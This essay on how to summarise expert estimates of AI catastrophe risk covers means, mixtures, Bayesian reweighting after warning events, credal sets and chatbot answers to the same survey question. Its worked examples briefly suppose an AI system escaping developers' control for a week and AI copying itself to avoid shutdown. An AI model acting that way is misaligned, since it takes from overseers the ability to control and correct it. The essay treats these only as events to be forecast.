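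Adamczewski's charts also contain a clearer case of two clusters than any of the ESPAI's published results on extinction. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents is close to 0% and another is close to 100%. The mean falls between them, as on the divided panel. The curves Adamczewski fitted to each person's three answers may sharpen the two peaks, because fitted curves can overshoot. One curve of the type used in earlier analyses reached 99.98% for a person who had said 90%. The split disappears for later dates, and by 2500 most respondents are nearly certain. The mean is then below the median, because a minority of doubters lowers it. So the median isn't always the more cautious figure, since it follows the majority.

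### What language models answer

Many people now ask chatbots what experts think, and chatbots tend to give one number. In Kauk's study of 241 language models, the mean answer to the general ESPAI question was 10.2% and the median was 10.0%, so the choice of average hardly matters. For the researchers ESPAI surveyed, however, the mean is more than three times the median.

A figure of 10% is a better summary of the researchers than 41% is of the divided panel, since many researchers gave exactly that answer. But the models' answers vary less than the researchers' do. Someone who asked five chatbots would probably get answers between about 4% and 16%, and might take this for agreement among experts, when five of the researchers could easily have answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

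Because the models agree so closely, averaging their answers also adds little accuracy. By the diversity prediction theorem, averaging a group's answers reduces the expected squared error by the variance of those answers, compared with picking one at random. The reduction is about 0.053 for the researchers and about 0.002 for the 241 models.

Kauk thinks the models probably echo human writing, which fits the fact that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The models' estimates are also converging, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released after. As more people consult these systems, human estimates could also drift towards 10%, and a future survey might find a single peak there that resulted more from chatbots than from new evidence about AI.

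Some of Kauk's results don't fit the idea that the models only repeat what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0% for a model priced at 3 cents per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% for one priced at $16. Longer reasoning left the best guess almost unchanged but raised the upper end of the range around it. Stronger models may have some information about their own abilities and use it in their estimates. Kauk considers this unproven, since newer models may just share more of their training data, and suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still answer 10%.

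## What do a mixture and a set of probabilities show that a mean does not?

An average does not show the individual estimates behind it. A mean of 41% could come from a panel split evenly between 2% and 80%, or from one on which everyone said 41%. A mixture and a credal set both distinguish these cases because they keep the group's separate opinions. A mixture includes the main opinions and gives each a weight, while a credal set has no weights.

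### Components, weights and widths

Each opinion in a mixture is a component. In the simplest mixture for the divided panel, the components are 2% and 80%, each with a weight of 50%.

Members of a camp rarely agree exactly, so a more realistic mixture also gives each component a width. Suppose the low camp's estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 1, and the high camp's follow one centred on 80% with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the low camp are then between 0.7% and 5.3%, and about two-thirds of the high camp are between 71% and 87%. The density of opinion at any estimate x is

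f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two bell curves and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

A mixture describes the panel if its weights are the shares of people in each camp, and it is a forecast if they are someone's probabilities that each camp is right. The two sets of weights can differ greatly, since half a panel may hold a view that a well-informed reader thinks has a 10% chance of being right. The calculations below treat the weights as probabilities.

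### Why the difference disappears in a single bet

For one bet on one event, a mixture gives the same odds as the weighted mean. Let wₖ be the chance that camp k is right, and pₖ the probability that camp k gives to a catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) = sum over all camps of P(camp k is right) × P(catastrophe, if camp k is right)

= w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The first line adds up the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the second is the linear pool. The pool for the divided panel is 41%, so a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe is $41, assuming the payout could be collected. Widths make no difference, because pₖ is then the camp's mean. With the widths above, the two means are about 3% and 79%, and the pool is still 41%.

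The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probabilities retells an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that shows what the single bet leaves out. In one tennis match, you know the players are about equally good. In another, you know one player is far better but not which one. Even odds are fair for both matches before they start. If the player serving first wins the opening set, you learn a little about the first match and a lot about the second.

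### What happens when evidence arrives

Suppose the two camps also forecast a warning event, such as an AI system staying outside its developers' control for a week. The low camp gives this a 10% chance and the high camp 60%. Each camp considers the event independent of catastrophe, so the low camp would still put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the high camp at 80% whether or not the event happened.

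An outsider who began with equal weights should still react, because one camp forecast the event much better than the other. Under Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies each camp's weight by the probability that camp gave to what actually happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the warning event happens, the high camp's weight becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%

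and the pooled figure rises from 41% to

86% × 80% + 14% × 2% ≈ 69%

If the event doesn't happen, the high camp's weight is 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%, and the pooled figure falls to 26%.

Suppose someone knows only the averages, 41% for catastrophe and 35% for the warning event, and has heard that everyone considers the two events independent. This person would put catastrophe at 41% whether or not the warning event happened.

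The answers depend on the starting weights, as the table shows for three different outsiders.

| Initial weight of the high camp | Pooled figure before | After the warning event | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 33% | 6% |
| 50% | 41% | 69% | 26% |
| 90% | 72% | 79% | 64% |

The starting weights matter less as evidence accumulates. After three such events, if each camp gives every event the same odds as the first, the outsider who started at 10% reaches 77% and the one who started at 90% reaches 80%. Neither can go above 80%, because reweighting can only move the pooled figure between the camps' own estimates. If the truth is outside that range, the pooled figure can reach it only if the camps revise their estimates.

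Reweighting also explains why the ordinary mean seems to depend on whether experts update their estimates before or after someone averages them. In the earlier example, experts at 10% and 50% heard news that was nine times as likely if a catastrophe was coming. Updating their mean gave 79%, but averaging their updated estimates of 50% and 90% gave 70%, because that average left the weights equal. Suppose the news had a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The expert at 10% gave it an 18% chance of appearing, and the expert at 50% gave it a 50% chance. Weighting the experts in proportion to those chances gives them weights of 26% and 74%, and their updated estimates then average 79%. The philosophers Stewart and Ojea Quintana derive the general rule as part of a proof in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*.

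The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration provides real numbers for the same calculation. The median sceptic saw a 1% chance that METR or a similar body would find, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant saw a 25% chance. The groups' median final estimates of the risk were 0.12% and 20%, so an outsider who weights the groups equally starts at 10%. If an evaluator finds that AI can do this, the concerned group's weight rises to 96% and the outsider's estimate to 19%. If none does, the weight falls to 43% and the estimate to about 9%. This assumes that neither group changes its own estimate, and it treats each median as the whole group's view. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to do little to close the gap between the groups, but a positive finding would nearly double this outsider's estimate.

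### What it is worth to know which camp is right

Bates argued that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, because an average risk helps little in designing a strategy. A mixture lets us estimate the value of that information.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and a government can do nothing, pay 15% of L for a measure that halves the risk, or pay 40% of L to remove it. The table gives the expected total cost of each option as a percentage of L.

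| Option | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 80% | At the mean of 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 80 | 41 |
| Half measure | 16 | 55 | 35.5 |
| Full precaution | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the government has to decide now, the half measure has the lowest expected cost. If it could first find out which camp was right, it would do nothing in one case and take the full precaution in the other, at an average cost of 21, so the information is worth 14.5% of L. Waiting to see whether the warning event happens would help less. The government would take the full precaution if it happened and do nothing otherwise, at an expected cost of about 31.

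A government that knew only the two means and assumed independence would conclude that watching for the warning event had no value. The calculation assumes that no catastrophe comes before the warning event and that the precaution still works afterwards.

### How averaging turns independence into dependence

In the warning example, both camps consider the event and the catastrophe independent, but their average does not. The mixture's probability that both happen is

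½ × 2% × 10% + ½ × 80% × 60% ≈ 24%

while the product of the two averages is 41% × 35%, or about 14%. If the events were independent under the average, these figures would be equal.

Some philosophers see this as a serious fault. *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, by Elkin and Wheeler, describes two meteorologists who are both sure that a biased coin has nothing to do with the weather. One gives rain tomorrow a 40% chance and heads a 20% chance, and the other gives them 55% and 60%. Their average puts the chance of heads and rain together at 20.5%, but multiplying their average chances of each gives 19%. Anyone who adopted the average would have to pay something, if only a fraction of a cent, to see the coin toss before forecasting the rain. Elkin and Wheeler call this clearly absurd.

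They also describe a case in which the dependence is right. Two urns have the same contents. One person is sure that each holds 99 red balls and one white, and another is sure that each holds 99 white and one red, so both think that a ball from the first urn would reveal nothing about the second. Once they discover that they disagree, the draw becomes informative. Someone who considers them equally likely to be right would put the chance of drawing a red ball from the second urn at 50%, and would raise it to 98% after drawing a red one from the first.

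Forecasts of AI warning events seem more like the urn example than the coin example. A person's estimates of an escape and of a catastrophe probably both depend on how capable and controllable they expect AI to be, so a bad forecast of one is a reason to doubt the other, whereas a coin toss is a much weaker test of a meteorologist. But if the low camp missed the warning event for a reason unrelated to its view of catastrophe, the jump from 41% to 69% would be a mistake.

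### Sets of probabilities without weights

The weights are the part of a mixture that people are most likely to dispute, and a credal set has no weights. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that evidence is sometimes too thin to justify any single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a common way to picture the set, as a committee in which each member has a definite opinion and the committee's opinion consists of all of theirs.

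Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to establish the field, worked mainly with the ends of the range. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The two are linked by

lower probability of an event = 1 − upper probability that it doesn't happen

For the divided panel, catastrophe has a lower probability of 2% and an upper probability of 80%, and no catastrophe has 20% and 98%.

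Elkin and Wheeler's two meteorologists put the chance of rain at 40% and 55%. Both would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and both would sell one for 55 cents or more. At prices in between, the first would sell and the second would buy. Elkin and Wheeler think that two equally well-informed people who discover such a disagreement should both adopt the set of probabilities. Each would then buy only at 40 cents or less and sell only at 55 cents or more.

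The panel's set could be the two numbers {2%, 80%} or the interval from 2% to 80%. Both have the same lower and upper probabilities, so publishing only those doesn't show which set was used. The two-number set shows that nobody gave an estimate in between. The interval could come from a divided panel or from one whose estimates were spread evenly across it.

### Should the gap be filled?

Levi required a credal set to be convex, meaning that if it contains two opinions, it also contains every weighted average of them. The set {2%, 80%} must then become the full interval from 2% to 80%. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes credal sets in machine learning as generally convex, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) allows any set of distributions and has a separate symbol for the set with all weighted averages added.

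Levi argued that someone who can't choose between two probabilities has suspended judgement, and shouldn't rule out in advance any position that might settle the matter. He wrote that weighted averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he never clearly explained why only weighted averages should count. For a single event the objection matters little, because any compromise between 2% and 80%, including the 22% that comes from averaging log-odds, is a weighted average of the two.

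In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992) objected that filling the gap can add opinions that we know to be wrong. Suppose a factory makes a die so that either a 1 comes up three times in twelve rolls on average and a 2 only once, or the other way round. A convex set for this die must include the possibility that both come up equally often, which the factory has ruled out. Odds in the middle are reasonable for one bet but sure to lose over a long series of bets.

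They also showed that filling the gap between two probabilities can make new choices acceptable. Levi counted an action as admissible if it has the best expected result under at least one probability in the set. In the table of precautions above, doing nothing is best below 30%, the half measure between 30% and 50%, and the full precaution above 50%. If the set is {2%, 80%}, the half measure is inadmissible because it is best at neither probability. If the set includes every probability from 2% to 80%, all three options are admissible. Kyburg and Pittarelli regard this as unnecessary indecision.

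That isn't always a fault, though. They discuss a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a group picks the option that minimises the largest loss any member suffers compared with that member's favourite. In the precaution example, the low camp loses 14 under the half measure and the high camp loses 15. The high camp would lose 40 if nothing were done, and the low camp would lose 38 under the full precaution. Savage's rule therefore picks the half measure, which the two-number set excludes. A government that judged each option only by its worst case would take the full precaution with either set, because the worst case is always at one end of the range.

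Their other argument is about money. A gambler believes that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 10% to 50% and that tosses are independent. Averaging the two extreme cases gives a 13% chance of two heads in a row and a 17% chance of heads followed by tails, which no coin with independent tosses could produce. An opponent sells the gambler a $13 ticket that pays $100 for two heads, and buys from the gambler, for $25.50, a ticket that pays $150 for heads and then tails. Both prices are fair according to the average. If h is the coin's true chance of heads, the opponent's expected profit in dollars is

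−250h² + 150h − 12.5

which is $10 at 30% and positive everywhere between 10% and 50%. At exactly 10% and exactly 50%, however, it is zero. So the average is exploitable if the truth could be in between, but not if one of the two extremes must be right.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give an accuracy-based reason for filling the gap. If a group reports 90%, both camps on the divided panel expect 80% to be more accurate. If it reports 41%, no other figure looks more accurate to both camps, because the low camp prefers a lower figure and the high camp a higher one. The figures that pass this test are exactly those in the interval. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a good argument against adding figures outside the range, but less obviously a good one against leaving out figures inside it.

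Stewart and Ojea Quintana see the set as common ground from which people who disagree can start an inquiry together. They work mainly with convex sets, which fill in the values between members' opinions, but don't insist on them. The filled set and the plain list of opinions both satisfy the two requirements that Genest proved no single-number rule can satisfy without following one expert. In the example with the experts at 10% and 50%, the list becomes {50%, 90%} whether the news arrives before or after someone combines their opinions. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, by the same philosophers, extends the result for convex sets to some other ways of revising probabilities. The plain list also preserves any independence that all the members accept.

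Whether a set of p(doom) values should include the middle depends on what the set is for. If it records what experts think, it should leave out the middle to show that nobody holds that view. But if it is a range of risks to plan for, it should include the middle, because both camps could be wrong. The factory die is a poor model here, since no manufacturer has told us that the risk must be either 2% or 80%.

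### What sets cost

A credal set built from the encyclopedia's list of 37 public figures runs from 0% to 99.95%. Without Andreessen, Booch, LeCun and Yampolskiy, it would run from 1% to 95%, which is still too wide to guide most decisions. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert who knew a group was going to use a set could deliberately stretch it to something like 1% to 99% by submitting an extreme figure. They see no settled way to give such experts less weight, and worry that leaving them out altogether may let a few favoured experts dictate the result.

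The set also doesn't show how many people hold each view. A panel with 90 people at 2% and 10 at 80% has the same credal set as one with 10 at 2% and 90 at 80%. Adding people can widen the range or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. The decision analyst Robert Nau objected that a larger pool of opinion ought to be able to give a more precise answer. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that a larger group naturally has less common ground, and that precision should come from evidence. This is a reasonable defence of using a set as a starting point for research, but a newspaper reader can't learn from the set how many experts are worried.

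Evidence doesn't always narrow a set of probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of 0% or 100% never changes, so a set that runs from 0% to 100% never shrinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. The divided panel has a milder version of the problem. Its set still runs from 2% to 80% after the warning event, because each camp considers the event irrelevant. Stewart and Ojea Quintana count this stability in favour of sets, but it means that the set can't reflect which camp made the better forecast, whereas the mixture moved to 69%.

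New evidence can even widen a set of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose one person from each side starts at 10%, and fast growth would triple the odds of catastrophe for one and cut them to a third for the other. If the growth happens, their set goes from a single value of 10% to {4%, 25%}. The set also widens if the growth doesn't happen, because each person's estimate then moves the opposite way. The mean after fast growth is about 14%, which doesn't show that they now disagree.

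Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed a compromise between a set and a mixture. They gave each probability in the set a measure of reliability, and made decisions using only those whose reliability was above a threshold. If we use the camps' weights as the measure and a threshold of 10%, the divided panel keeps both camps after one warning event, when the low camp's weight is 14%. After a second event, the low camp's weight is below 3%, and only the high camp's 80% is left. The threshold is as open to dispute as the weights, but people may find it easier to agree that a camp is no longer credible than to agree on how credible it is.

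All these sets describe disagreement between people, each of whom has given one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers how much each person knows. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. If asked for a single probability, you might say one in three, based on the faces you have seen.

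Lohn calls the first figure Belief and the second Plausibility, and suggests replacing a single p(doom) with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. A p(doom) of 25% could come from (0.25, 0.75, 0), which leaves no room for ignorance, or from (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which is almost all ignorance. The three numbers would help distinguish people who answer 50% because they have no idea from people who have weighed the evidence and found it balanced. However, Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper probabilities, particularly after someone has combined conflicting expert estimates. It is also impossible to recover the three numbers from estimates already published.

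### What mixtures cost

A mixture avoids most of these problems, but only because someone has chosen its weights. Weights based on headcounts are easy to get but depend on who answered the survey. Track records would be a better basis, but superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the XPT's short-term questions, so their records give no reason to move far from equal weights. The choice matters a lot, because in the table of starting weights the same warning event takes one outsider to 33% and another to 79%.

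A mixture of two bell curves fitted to the AI researchers' answers in percentages would probably have a narrow curve for the peak and a wide one for the tail. The people in the wide curve might have nothing in common except that they didn't answer something close to 5%. It would make no sense to reweight that group as a camp after a warning event, because its members never shared a forecast. Before treating the components of a mixture as schools of thought, an analyst would need to know that the people in each one also agree about something other than p(doom).

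### A summary that readers can check

Most published data on p(doom) don't include forecasts of warning events or any basis other than headcounts for weighting the estimates. For these data, a plain description works better than a mixture or a set of probabilities. It should include a histogram in percentages and another in log-odds, the quantiles (at least the median and the range of the middle half), the share of people above a few stated thresholds, and each group's median next to the exact question the group answered.

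For the survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, such a summary would include the question, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". It would also show that the median answer was 25%, the middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%, about a quarter of respondents answered 50% or more, and 15% answered 70% or more.

The four quarters of the answers, each with about 15 people, make a rough histogram on both scales.

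| Answers | People per percentage point | People per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5–14% | 1.6 | 13 |
| 14–25% | 1.3 | 21 |
| 25–50% | 0.6 | 13 |
| 50–95% | 0.3 | 5 |

The single peak is at the bottom of the range in percentages but between 14% and 25% in log-odds. Rows this wide would hide a small bump at 50%, so the full histograms are worth publishing.

The question the group answered doesn't mention AI, so the 25% isn't strictly the group's p(doom). The nearest comparison is the 2023 ESPAI question about AI advances within 100 years, which had a median of 5%. The fivefold gap therefore combines a difference between groups with a difference in what they were estimating.

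The thresholds should come from decisions where possible. With the three precautions above, the best choice is to do nothing below 30%, take the half measure between 30% and 50%, and take the full precaution above 50%. The summit's median was 25%, so more than half of the attendees would do nothing. About a quarter were at or above 50%. The mean of 34% would point to the half measure, which fewer than a quarter of them would choose.
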